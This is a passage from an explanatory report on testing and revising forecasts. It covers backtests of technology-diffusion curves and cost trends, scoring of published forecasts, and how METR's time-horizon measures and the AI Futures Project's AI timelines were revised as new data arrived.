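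The survey also covers a narrower range of opinion than Cunningham's list, which includes models in which growth reaches 18 or 30 per cent. The median economist in the survey expected 3.3 per cent even with rapid progress. The survey displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to them. Cunningham could therefore be right about people who make extreme forecasts even if Karger and colleagues are right about typical economists.

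The 78.7 per cent includes uncertainty about recessions, wars and immigration as well as AI, since GDP depends on all of them. The split varies by question. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement within a scenario makes up 39.7 per cent of the variance.

### Finding assumptions that nobody listed

All of these methods test assumptions that the forecaster has written down. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that independent groups also challenge the core assumptions of influential AI models. Anyone with the published forecast and its sources can start with four checks.

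Tracing a number to its source should lead to a measurement or an admitted guess. Tadepalli's 0.61 comes from GATE, and models of that kind draw on estimates of how firms across the whole economy substitute capital for labour. None of those estimates concerns AI research. Some numbers are the output of another model. Tadepalli found that a published growth rate of 110 per cent a year for software researchers came from fitting a model, so he used staff counts instead. Treating a model's output as data would partly assume the answer.

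**Solve backwards for the value a headline needs.** The forecaster sets the formula equal to the published result, fills in every factor but one, and calculates the missing one. In Karger and colleagues' survey, growth is 1.3 points a year higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, which makes GDP about 6.5 per cent larger after five years. GDP rises about 2.7 times as much as TFP in Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, so this would take a TFP gain of about 2.4 per cent. The economists also expected AI to assist with 24 per cent of working hours in the rapid scenario and 8 per cent in the slow one. With a labour share of 0.6, the gain per task has to satisfy

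0.024 = 0.6 × 0.16 × gain per task

The answer is 0.25, a cost saving of about 22 per cent. That is less than the 27 per cent Acemoglu assumed on the basis of early experiments, even though the rapid scenario describes AI that surpasses people at most tasks. The medians come from separate questions, so few economists may hold this combination of views. But a reader who thinks such AI would save far more than 22 per cent knows which assumption to dispute. If AI halved the cost of the work it assisted with, the same calculation would put GDP about 18 per cent higher.

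**Units, dates and definitions need checking.** Tadepalli's growth rate for research staff is 0.86 log points a year, which means that staff numbers grow 2.4-fold annually. Misreading it as 86 per cent growth would raise the estimated efficiency returns from 1.07 to 1.5. He measures staff growth since late 2022, but his main efficiency estimate runs from April 2024 to November 2025. Counting research and engineering staff across the whole sector, whose numbers grow by only about 23 per cent a year, would put the returns above 4.

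Definitions can move a forecast even further. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

**One way to find a deciding assumption is to look for a number that several forecasts share.** Examples are the 23 per cent profitable share and METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project uses the time horizon to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use it to estimate the effect of slower compute growth, and Tadepalli uses its growth rate to calculate capability returns. If METR's tasks make AI's progress on long projects look faster than it is, the error affects all three forecasts. It would matter least for Tadepalli's, where the growth of the time horizon accounts for almost none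 of the variance.

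## Checking past forecasts against what happened

Sensitivity analysis shows which assumption affects a forecast most, but not whether forecasters tend to get that assumption right. Researchers check this in two ways. In retrospective scoring, they compare previously published forecasts with the outcomes. In a backtest, they run a forecasting method on data up to an earlier date and compare its output with what happened afterwards.

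Published forecasts cannot draw on knowledge of what happened later, but there are few of them, and many are too vague to score. A backtest can produce thousands of forecasts from one method, but the researcher already knows how things turned out, and that knowledge can influence the test.

Hindsight usually affects a backtest in subtler ways than giving the method later data. A researcher might choose a curve because it fits complete histories well, or test only technologies that succeeded. The measure may also be newer than the forecast date. METR first published its time horizon in 2025, although the series goes back to models from 2019. A backtest of that trend from 2022 would use scores that no forecaster had then, on tasks that METR chose later.

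### Measuring the error

If a forecaster expected 30 per cent of firms to use AI and 20 per cent did, the ratio of forecast to outcome is 1.5. The median ratio over many forecasts shows whether they tend to be too high or too low, but not how large the errors are. For example, ratios of 0.5, 1 and 2 have a median of 1, even though two of the three forecasts are wrong by a factor of two.

To measure the size of the errors, researchers take the natural logarithm of the ratio of each forecast to its outcome, ignore the sign and find the median. A median of 0.69 means that half the forecasts were within a factor of two of the outcome, and a median of 1 means that half were within a factor of 2.7.

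Forecasts given as ranges can be checked for calibration. If a forecaster gives 90 per cent ranges for 100 quantities, about 90 of the outcomes should fall inside them. If only 60 do, the ranges are too narrow. This check needs many forecasts, because with only ten, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has about a one-in-four chance that eight or fewer outcomes fall inside the ranges. Well-calibrated ranges can still be too wide to be useful.

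### A backtest on 120 technologies

*Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, a working paper by Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), tests S-curves on 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. The detailed results below come from Wagenvoort's thesis, which includes a version of the paper as a chapter.

For each technology, the team cut off the data when uptake reached 5, 10, 25 or 50 per cent of its final level, fitted a curve to the earlier readings and forecast the rest. They used the final level only to set the cut-offs, not to fit the curves. At the 5 per cent cut-off, only 68 technologies had the five readings that the method needs.

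The Bayesian method starts from a broad range of plausible ceilings, speeds and dates, and narrows that range with each technology's data. This gives a spread of possible futures, and the median is the point forecast. The team fitted the Richards, logistic and Gompertz curves this way.

In the table, the typical error is the factor by which forecasts were too high or too low, averaged over all later levels of uptake. The median ratio is the forecast divided by the outcome, so a value below 1 means forecasts were usually too low.

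| Data cut off at | Typical error, Richards | Typical error, logistic | Typical error, Gompertz | Median ratio, Richards | Median ratio, logistic | Median ratio, Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of final level | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.07 | 1.22 | 0.72 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.35 | 1.27 | 1.13 |

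The thesis repeats the working paper's headline figure, that forecasts from 5 per cent diffusion are accurate to within a factor of two, but its own results show larger errors. From the 5 per cent cut-off, the Richards curve was typically wrong by a factor of 2.5, and by 2.8 at the point where a technology reached half its final level. When the errors are grouped by years ahead instead of by level of uptake, the factor is between 2 and 2.5 for the first 30 years.

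The thesis describes these errors as typically below 100 per cent and treats that as a factor of two. But the errors are in logs, where an error of 100 per cent is a factor of 2.7, which probably explains the difference. A factor of two fairly describes forecasts made from 10 per cent diffusion onwards. If a forecast made at 5 per cent diffusion is that 30 per cent of firms will use a technology, there is roughly an even chance that the true figure lies between 12 and 75 per cent.

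Wagenvoort prefers the Richards curve to the Gompertz curve, even though the Gompertz has smaller errors at three of the four cut-offs. He argues that the Gompertz forecasts are biased downwards, and that this bias happens to cancel upward errors caused by noise. The table supports him at the 5 per cent cut-off, where Gompertz forecasts were typically about half the outcome. At 50 per cent, when a technology is halfway up its curve, the Gompertz forecasts were instead too high by 13 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the Richards forecasts, and the Gompertz ranges were about as well calibrated.

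The forecasts were poorly calibrated at first. If a forecast gives a 70 per cent chance that uptake will stay below some level, uptake should stay below that level for 70 per cent of technologies. For the Richards curve, the largest gap between the stated probability and the actual share of technologies averaged 23 percentage points across the four cut-offs. Most of the error was at the upper end, because uptake exceeded the forecast ranges too often. The team therefore widened the ranges, the upper half more than the lower, and the average gap fell to 13 points.

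The width of the ranges is still unsettled. The thesis gives a 90 per cent range for solar power in 2050 of 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year, and the working paper gives roughly 18 to 290, though their medians are close, at 80 and 85. The world generated 31 petawatt-hours of electricity from all sources in 2024, so both ranges run from about half that amount to many times as much.

### The failure on nuclear power

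Wagenvoort also ran the method on cases he chose because they were hard, and it did worst on nuclear power. With data up to 1974, when nuclear output was growing very fast, the median forecast for 2024 was about 11,000 terawatt-hours of useful energy. That was more than four times the actual figure of about 2,500.

Accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 each sharply slowed the growth of nuclear power. After Chernobyl, annual growth fell from about 15 to 5 per cent. A curve fitted in 1974 could not have accounted for these slowdowns. The same method did reasonably well with data up to 1984, because those data included the slowdown after Three Mile Island.

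The 2024 outcome still fell inside the lower end of the 95 per cent range from 1974. That supports the method's calibration, but the range would have been little help to a government deciding how many reactors to build. A curve fitted to AI uptake has the same limitation, since an accident or a new law could change adoption without any warning in the data.

### Technologies missing from the test

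The working paper's abstract presents the result as a validated method for any technology that follows an S-curve. Wagenvoort kept 120 of the 1,362 data series he started with, and the table shows why he removed the others.

| Reason for removing a series | Number removed |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten readings | 404 |
| Uptake had not reached 80% of its estimated ceiling | 290 |
| Fewer than five readings below 35% of the ceiling | 211 |
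| Duplicate of another series for the same technology | 302 |
| No clear ceiling, erratic data or not a technology | 34 |
| Nearly identical to another series | 1 |

Most of these rules are sensible, since a backtest needs to know where each curve ended. But together they limit the accuracy figures to technologies that completed an S-curve, and a forecaster at 5 per cent diffusion does not know whether the technology will complete one. Wagenvoort acknowledges that S-curve diffusion is an assumption of his model and that the public databases he used favour successful technologies.

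Testing forecasts only on technologies that completed their diffusion curves could make the ranges look much better calibrated than they are. Suppose 90 per cent ranges contain the outcome for 90 of 100 such technologies. If another 20 looked the same at 5 per cent diffusion but then collapsed, and all 20 fell outside their ranges, the ranges would contain the outcome for only 90 of 120, or 75 per cent.

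The selection includes some technologies that fell short of expectations. Nuclear electricity is among the 120 because its share of the world's energy rose and then levelled off at a few per cent. A technology that stalls but stays in use looks like a complete S-curve with a low ceiling. The selection leaves out technologies that vanished early, or that nobody recorded because they never spread.

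Wagenvoort had removed some series partly on subjective judgement. When he restored most of them, bringing the total to 154, and repeated the test, the results barely changed, so those choices did not drive the findings. The repeat test cannot show what would happen with failed technologies, because the restored series had also passed the earlier filters.

Information about the outcomes also leaked into the backtest through its parameters. The team used all 120 complete histories to set the shape of the Richards curve and how much one year's irregularity carries over to the next, and fitted the stretching of the ranges to the backtest's own errors. Calibration hardly changed when Wagenvoort refitted the stretching with each technology left out in turn, and shape values between 0.5 and 1 gave similar forecasts. These leaks therefore seem small compared with the effect of how the technologies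 were selected.

The choice of curve is harder to check this way. In a Santa Fe Institute seminar, J. Doyne Farmer, a co-author of the working paper, described a version of the project that used 47 technologies and a Gompertz curve, and called the shape of the S-curves remarkably universal in that version too. With 120 technologies, the team found that Gompertz forecasts from early data were strongly biased.

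Users of these results also need to know which row of the accuracy table applies. Wagenvoort estimates that solar power is at 2.2 per cent of its eventual level, with a 90 per cent range of 0.3 to 14 per cent. Within that range, solar could fall in either of the first two rows or at an earlier stage that the backtest did not cover. AI uptake has the same problem, because its eventual level is unknown.

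### Forecasts of technology costs

Cost forecasts are easier to backtest than uptake forecasts because they don't require estimating a ceiling. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used yearly cost records for products such as transistors, solar panels, beer and industrial chemicals. They assumed that each technology's cost changes by a fixed percentage every year, plus a random shock that permanently shifts its path.

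They deliberately used a simple method. For every possible starting year in a technology's history, they calculated the average change over the previous five years and extended it up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies.

The errors grew as the model predicted. If τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, the average squared error in the log of the cost is roughly proportional to

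τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from new shocks, which add up over time. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, and it grows much faster. With five years of past changes, the two terms are equal five years ahead, and the second is four times as large 20 years ahead. With the same five years of data, the typical error is about five times as large for a ten-year forecast as for a one-year forecast, and nine times as large for a 20-year forecast. Using 16 years of past changes instead of five cuts the typical 20-year error by about a third.

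The formula is a useful warning about AI trends because they rest on short records. If METR's time horizon behaved like these costs, extending a trend from two years of data four years ahead would give a squared error of 4 from new shocks and 8 from the trend estimate, so most of the uncertainty would come from estimating the doubling time.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast ranges were well calibrated partly because they tuned them to the observed errors. When they assumed that each year's shock was independent of the last, the predicted squared errors were only about half the actual ones. Allowing shocks to persist into the following year fixed this. They set the strength of that persistence at 0.63 to match the observed errors, whereas averaging the estimates for individual technologies gave 0.25. They consider this a minor use of the test data, since they fitted only one number to over 6,000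 forecasts. But those forecasts overlap heavily, so they provide much less independent evidence than 6,000 separate forecasts would.

Selection is a larger concern here too. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the full record. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known that nuclear power would be one of them. The test therefore shows how well trends continue for technologies that kept improving, but it cannot show how often improvement stops. Even within the selected group, progress at the longest horizons was slightly slower than forecast.

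### Scoring what people published

Published forecasts can err in the same direction for a long time. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. They recommend using expert opinion and statistical methods side by side, because experts can share information, follow one another or have a stake in the answer.

*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel of technologists and futurists later judged fewer than half of them to be good and timely forecasts. If "very likely" meant a probability of 90 per cent, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident.

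About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with 50 per cent or less in each of the other eight fields. Albright asks whether steady trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, made computing easier to predict. That is plausible, but the fields averaged only 11 forecasts each, so a few lucky guesses could account for much of the gap.

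Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti found a similar pattern in forecasts of military technology made 20 to 30 years ahead. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than those about physical effects. Both results concern whether a capability would exist. They provide little evidence about forecasts of how widely people would use it or how it would affect the economy, which are the harder questions for AI.

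Two methods of forecasting solar power have missed in opposite directions. In 2015, Farmer and Lafond compared a simple extrapolation of solar's growth with an IEA scenario that assumed a large expansion of renewable energy. The extrapolation had solar supplying 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027, while the IEA scenario had solar panels generating 16 per cent of electricity in 2050.

Solar panels supplied 2.4 per cent of the world's useful energy in 2024, according to Wagenvoort. That share would have to double every year to reach 20 per cent by 2027, but solar output has been growing by about 30 per cent a year. The 2.4 and 20 per cent figures may be based on different definitions of energy, but no reasonable definition would close a gap that large.

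The IEA figure looks far too low. In 2024, solar panels' output was equivalent to about 6 per cent of the world's electricity generation. If solar output keeps growing by 30 per cent a year and electricity generation by 3 per cent, solar's share will reach 16 per cent in about 2028. If solar output grows by only 15 per cent a year, its share will get there in about 2033, still 17 years earlier than in the IEA's scenario. Because the IEA's figure was a scenario rather than a forecast, it is fairer to say that its assumed growth rate was wrong than that the agency predicted badly. Wagenvoort concludes more generally that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for cutting emissions.

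He also backtested solar power from 2010, when it supplied 0.04 per cent of useful energy. The median forecast was again too low. Every later reading fell in the upper part of the 95 per cent range, and the 2024 reading was only just inside it. In the same test on wind power, most forecasts were too high.

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviews 25 studies of trend extrapolation and notes that forecasters have no generally accepted best method. The choice depends on the data, the field and the purpose of the forecast.

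### Which AI forecasts can be scored

Very few forecasts of AI's economic effects have reached a date when they can be checked. Acemoglu's estimate covers ten years, and its yearly effect of about 0.07 percentage points would be too small to distinguish from normal variation in TFP growth. Goldman Sachs forecast a gain that starts after widespread adoption but gave no date for that, so results from any one year could not disprove it. Most checks so far have therefore covered AI's abilities and the number of people using it.

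The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, has begun to score forecasts of AI's abilities. On one hard coding test, the median forecast was a score of 14 per cent, and AI reached 33 per cent. The forecast was 0.42 times the outcome counting problems solved, but 1.28 times the outcome counting problems failed (86 per cent forecast, 67 per cent actual). Ratios are a poor measure for scores with a fixed maximum, so it is clearest to say that the forecast was 19 percentage points too low. One question is not enough to show that experts are always too cautious.

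*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, by contrast overestimated the early pace of progress. It describes AI systems surpassing people at most cognitive work within a few years. When the project graded its early predictions, it found that progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario described. A later grading raised the estimate to about 75 per cent.

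When progress is slower than forecast, the percentage delay is larger than the percentage shortfall in pace. At 65 per cent of the forecast pace, progress that the scenario expected in 24 months would take about 37. At 75 per cent, it would take 32. If progress stayed that slow, the project's dates would slip by several months for every year of the scenario, but its sequence of events could still be right.

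The project graded its own predictions, so it decided which ones counted and how to judge ambiguous ones. An independent grader could reach a higher or lower percentage from the same events. The early predictions also cover a period when progress depended mainly on existing trends, so a score for the first year or two hardly tests the scenario's most important claim, that AI will later speed up its own development.

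Developers, economists and machine-learning experts also misjudged AI in METR's 2025 trial. All three groups expected it to save time, but the work took longer with it. Experts had therefore underestimated AI's score on a test and overestimated its usefulness in a real job. Both errors are possible because a higher test score does not necessarily save anyone time.

### Was the rate, the ceiling or the definition wrong?

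A forecast can miss because growth was faster or slower than assumed, because it stopped at a different level, or because the outcome data covered something other than what was forecast. To tell these apart, a researcher can replace one assumption with the value later observed and see how much of the error remains.

Wagenvoort did this with the ceiling. He gave the method each technology's true final level and used it to predict when uptake would reach a quarter, half, three-quarters and 90 per cent of that level. The table shows the median number of years by which the predicted date was later than the actual date.

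| Data cut off at | Technologies | A quarter of the final level | Half | Three-quarters | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of final level | 56 | 4.7 years late | 7.9 | 12.0 | 12.1 |
| 10% of final level | 86 | 1.1 years late | 1.6 | 3.3 | 6.0 |

Even with the correct ceiling, the forecasts put uptake too late, so the fitted speeds were also wrong. In the main backtest, speeds fitted at the 5 per cent cut-off were typically about a quarter lower than those fitted to the complete histories. In the simulations in the section on uptake curves, by contrast, early data gave nearly unbiased speeds. On artificial data that followed Wagenvoort's model exactly, the fitted speeds were only about 6 per cent too low, so real technologies must depart from the model. He suspects that the model misrepresents the irregular growth of the first few years.

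Underestimating the speed by a quarter explains only part of the error. In another simulation, where the ceilings were known, that mistake alone typically put forecasts off by a factor of about 1.5 at the point where technologies reached half their final level. The real backtest was off by a factor of 2.8. Much of the rest probably came from misestimating the ceiling, because accuracy improved substantially when Wagenvoort gave the method a rough idea of how far along its curve each technology was. He argues that an analyst could judge this from the shape of the data. That is doubtful for AI uptake, since curves with ceilings of 40 and 91 per cent fit the Census readings about equally well.

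Later in a technology's life, forecasts tend to overestimate the speed of uptake rather than underestimate it. *In Situ Technological Innovation Diffusion Rate Accuracy Assessment* (Parvin, Beruvides and Tercero-Gómez, 2022) fitted logistic and Bass curves to 42 technologies, from refrigerators to smartphones, using data up to various points in each life cycle, and compared the fitted speed with the speed from the full history. Both curves were more likely to overestimate the speed between the 50 and 70 per cent points. At the halfway point, the worst estimates were more than 250 per cent too high. At 90 per cent, none was wrong by more than about 16 per cent. Because the direction of the likely error depends on the stage of uptake, a forecaster cannot correct every estimate by the same amount.

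Definitions cause a different kind of miss, as in the Census Bureau's survey of firms. In September 2025, the survey found that 9.6 per cent of firms were using AI, up 3.9 points in a year. A forecaster who extended that trend would have predicted 13.5 per cent for September 2026. The survey's figure for that month was 24.6 per cent, which looks like a miss of 11 points.

Most of that gap comes from the change in the question's wording in November 2025. If the new wording added about 7 points, the corrected forecast would be 20.5 per cent and the error about 4 points. If it multiplied the old rate by 1.7, the corrected forecast would be 23 per cent and the error less than 2 points. Uptake did speed up, but someone who compared only the two published numbers would wrongly attribute the whole error to the assumed speed of uptake.

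## Revising an assumption when new data arrive

A forecaster who finds that an assumption was wrong has to decide how far to move it. In Bayesian updating, the forecaster takes a weighted average of the old estimate and the new data. Switching to the newest figure would throw away the older evidence, and a single new study can be wrong too.

### One parameter and one audit

Several forecasts of generative AI take their 23 per cent profitable share from a study of computer vision. Suppose a forecaster gives that figure the weight of a sample of 20 tasks, with AI paying for itself in 4.6 of them. A fictional audit of 80 tasks exposed to generative AI then finds that AI pays for itself in 36, or 45 per cent.

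revised share = (4.6 + 36) ÷ (20 + 80) = 40.6%

Acemoglu's ten-year gain would rise in proportion, from 0.66 to 1.17 per cent. The revised figure depends on how much weight the old number is given, as the table shows.

| Weight of the old 23% | Revised share | TFP gain over ten years in Acemoglu's formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 1.29% |
| 20 tasks | 40.6% | 1.17% |
| 80 tasks | 34% | 0.98% |
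| 400 tasks | 26.7% | 0.77% |

Svanberg and colleagues priced 420 combinations of tasks and activities, but a weight of 400 would overstate how relevant their computer vision study is to chatbots. The weight of 20 is a judgement, and a forecaster should publish it.

The audit may also deserve less weight if its 80 tasks came from a few similar firms. They might then provide only as much information as 20 independent tasks, and the revised share would be 34 per cent. An audit that counts tasks equally also measures something different from a share weighted by pay.

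Before updating, the forecaster can check how likely the new data were under the old estimate of 23 per cent. If that estimate had a weight of 20, the chance of an audit finding 36 or more profitable tasks was about 3 per cent. With a weight of 400, the chance was far below one in a thousand. A forecaster who gave the estimate that much weight should suspect that the audit and the vision study measured different things, in which case averaging them would make little sense.

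The formula also assumes that the true share stays constant, but falling costs would raise it. Suppose a second fictional audit a year later finds that 48 of 80 tasks are cost-effective to automate. If all the earlier evidence keeps its full weight of 100 tasks, the estimated share is 49 per cent. Halving that weight because the evidence is a year old raises the estimate to 53 per cent.

### Updating a whole curve

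The same rule works on an uptake curve. In *Predicting future insurance markets*, Maier and Scherer (2026) apply it to the Bass model to forecast the number of privately owned electric cars in Germany. The model has a rate of independent adoption (p), a rate of imitation (q) and a ceiling (m). Maier and Scherer start with a range of plausible values for p and q, taken from earlier products. As each count of registered cars arrives, they give more weight to the values that fit it well. They then simulate future paths from the reweighted values and add random shocks.

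At the middle of the starting values, new purchases were forecast to peak in about 2037. Five and a half years of quarterly counts moved the forecast peak to around 2056.

Maier and Scherer could not estimate the ceiling, m, reliably so early in the curve, so they fixed it at 41 million cars. Other ceilings changed the forecast made before any data came in, but made little difference to the updated forecast up to 2040. This is reassuring only up to 2040, because the updated curve is still far from any of the ceilings by then.

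The method's main advantage is that its ranges reflect the uncertainty of forecasts made from early data. When Maier and Scherer fitted the curve in the usual way, without starting values, the ranges were far too narrow and shifted drastically as more data arrived. The starting values matter less as data accumulate. Two different sets gave different first forecasts but similar ones once all the data were included.

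A single odd reading at the end of the series can still skew the forecast. Maier and Scherer recommend judging whether such a reading is an outlier and, if so, waiting for later data before updating. This is sensible when the reading reflects a car subsidy that is about to expire, but it also lets a forecaster set aside unwelcome evidence.

Another option is a Kalman filter, which predicts the next reading, compares it with the actual one and corrects the estimates by part of the difference. Maier and Scherer consider an extended version useful mainly for models whose equations have no exact solution.

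### Widening the range

New data can widen a forecast's range. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that evidence of slower progress could make its dates less certain, because it would spread the possibilities over more years.

Past errors can show how wide a range should be. Suppose a method's 90 per cent ranges contained the outcome in only 65 per cent of backtests. If its errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, the ranges need to be 1.76 times as wide on that scale. The range around a forecast of 30 per cent uptake would then widen from 20 to 45 per cent to about 15 to 61 per cent.

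Wagenvoort widens the forecast range by an amount that depends on how far a technology has spread, so a forecaster has to estimate that spread first. Widening the range corrects overconfidence, but it doesn't change the central forecast or show which assumption caused the errors.

### METR's correction of March 2026

Data sometimes change because the measurement changed, as when the Census Bureau reworded its question. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it calculated time horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the mistake.

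METR gives each AI model about 230 tasks and fits a curve that shows its success rate falling as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 per cent. The fit included a regularisation penalty that discouraged steep curves, so every curve came out slightly too flat.

The most capable models succeed at most of METR's tasks, so their success curves fall to 50 per cent near the longest tasks in the data, and a flatter curve reaches 50 per cent at a longer task length. In METR's formula, the 50 per cent horizon is the 80 per cent horizon multiplied by 4^(1/slope). If the 80 per cent horizon is 2 hours, a slope of 1 gives a 50 per cent horizon of 8 hours, and a flatter slope of 0.8 gives about 11 hours.

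Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent but raised those of weak models. It also generally raised the 80 per cent horizons. The correction could therefore make progress look slower to a forecaster who uses 50 per cent horizons and faster to one who uses 80 per cent horizons.

Mixing old and corrected values would be misleading. Suppose a model's horizon was 15 hours under the old values and its successor's is 15 hours under the corrected ones. There would seem to be no progress, but if the correction lowers the older model's score by 20 per cent, the horizon rose from 12 hours to 15.

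A 20 per cent cut directly shifts a forecast date by only about a month at a doubling time of 89 days, because it is about a third of a doubling. METR's other choices matter more. The table shows how some of them change the result for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

| Change to the calculation | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None (after the correction) | 12 hours |
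| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7.2 hours |
| Leave out public tasks and adjust for errors | 5.3 hours |

The 9-hour figure is odd because a better record produces a shorter horizon. Without stray failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve is steeper and crosses 50 per cent sooner. METR stresses that the adjustment for task lengths is very uncertain, and it considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

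METR had already changed that choice in January. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a larger task set, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. Only five of the 31 have measured human completion times, and METR estimated the rest.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project uses METR's time horizons, so its forecasts can change because of new models, new measurements or new assumptions. In April 2026, its forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland brought forward their median dates for the Automated Coder, Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project gave four reasons for the changes.

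| Change in April 2026 | What kind of change it was |
|---|---|
| Results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | New observations |
| Switch to METR's larger task set | New measurement |
| Doubling time cut from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) | New estimate, partly from the two changes above and partly from reanalysing old data |
| Required horizon at 80% success cut from three years to one (Kokotajlo only) | Changed assumption |

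The next table shows roughly how much each change contributed to Kokotajlo's revision. It gives the time needed to go from Opus 4.6's 80 per cent horizon of about 70 minutes to the required horizon, assuming a constant doubling time and a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Required horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three working years | 68 months | 49 months |
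| One working year | 59 months | 43 months |

The two changes together cut 25 months from the forecast. The shorter doubling time accounts for 16 to 19 of these and the lower requirement for 6 to 9, depending on which change is applied first. The project's more complex model gave a shift of about a year and a half, but this split suggests that the assumption of a lower requirement explains only a quarter to a third of that shift. Lifland's date moved about as far without that assumption.

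Forecasters can check the doubling time against the next few models, but they can't measure the required horizon until an Automated Coder exists. Kokotajlo lowered the required horizon because Opus 4.6 impressed him, although that model's score had already helped to shorten the doubling time. He counted the same evidence twice, unless his impression rested on something the score missed.

An earlier revision came mostly from changed assumptions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put full coding automation three to five years later than the project's previous model did, in large part because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

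In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added ways to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive without using time horizons (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Its preferred method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made them twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. On these estimates, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. Starting from his rough lower bound of 1.04 times gives spring 2030.

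The third method used AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which gave him some confidence. The methods are not fully independent, because he chose the inputs for all three and they feed the same model. The project acknowledged that its forecasters might have chosen inputs that confirmed their views.

The biggest revision came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused around 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. The probability of that happening by November had been less than 4 per cent in their model, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

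They kept the model's existing parameter distributions and updated the forecast by retaining only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would prefer to its entire human research staff, was then February 2027. The date was later when the futures also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

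Filtering is Bayesian updating, but here it relies on the tail of the distribution from a model that had just failed a test. A surprise of that size should also lower confidence in the model. Suppose a forecaster is 90 per cent sure of a model under which the observation had a 4 per cent chance, and 10 per cent sure of a rival under which it had a 20 per cent chance. The observation raises the rival's probability to about 36 per cent. Lifland and colleagues looked for what their model had got wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

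Their overall forecast is that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Naam argues for a revision in the opposite direction in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR-based forecasts implied. His evidence concerns another company and a different measure, so both findings could be accurate. But forecasters who respond strongly to METR's report should give OpenAI's data some weight too.

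### Rules for revising a forecast

In these cases, readers can separate data from assumptions only because the forecasters published their reasons. METR keeps a dated log of changes to its time horizons and shows the old version beside the new one. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists its forecasters' past medians and links to what they wrote at the time.

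Old forecasts also need to stay visible for anyone to score them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited her 14 January forecast that the longest 50 per cent horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By 5 March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative. She could say so clearly because she had published a number, a date and a range. Her forecast that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal was harder to judge. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that she first thought it had failed, then found the case more ambiguous.

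Rules fixed in advance stop forecasters from deciding how much weight to give new evidence after seeing how it would change the forecast. For the profitable share, a forecaster could commit to giving the 23 per cent estimate the weight of 20 tasks, updating it every January with any audit of at least 50 tasks, and re-examining the whole model if a result had less than a 5 per cent chance under that model. The fictional audit and METR's report on Anthropic would both trigger a re-examination.

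Fixed rules can also tie a forecaster to a measure that stops working. A forecaster who had promised to use only METR's time horizons would have been relying on unreliable measurements once models passed the 16-hour limit. When a method has to change, the forecaster can run the old and new versions on the same data and publish both results to show the effect of the change.

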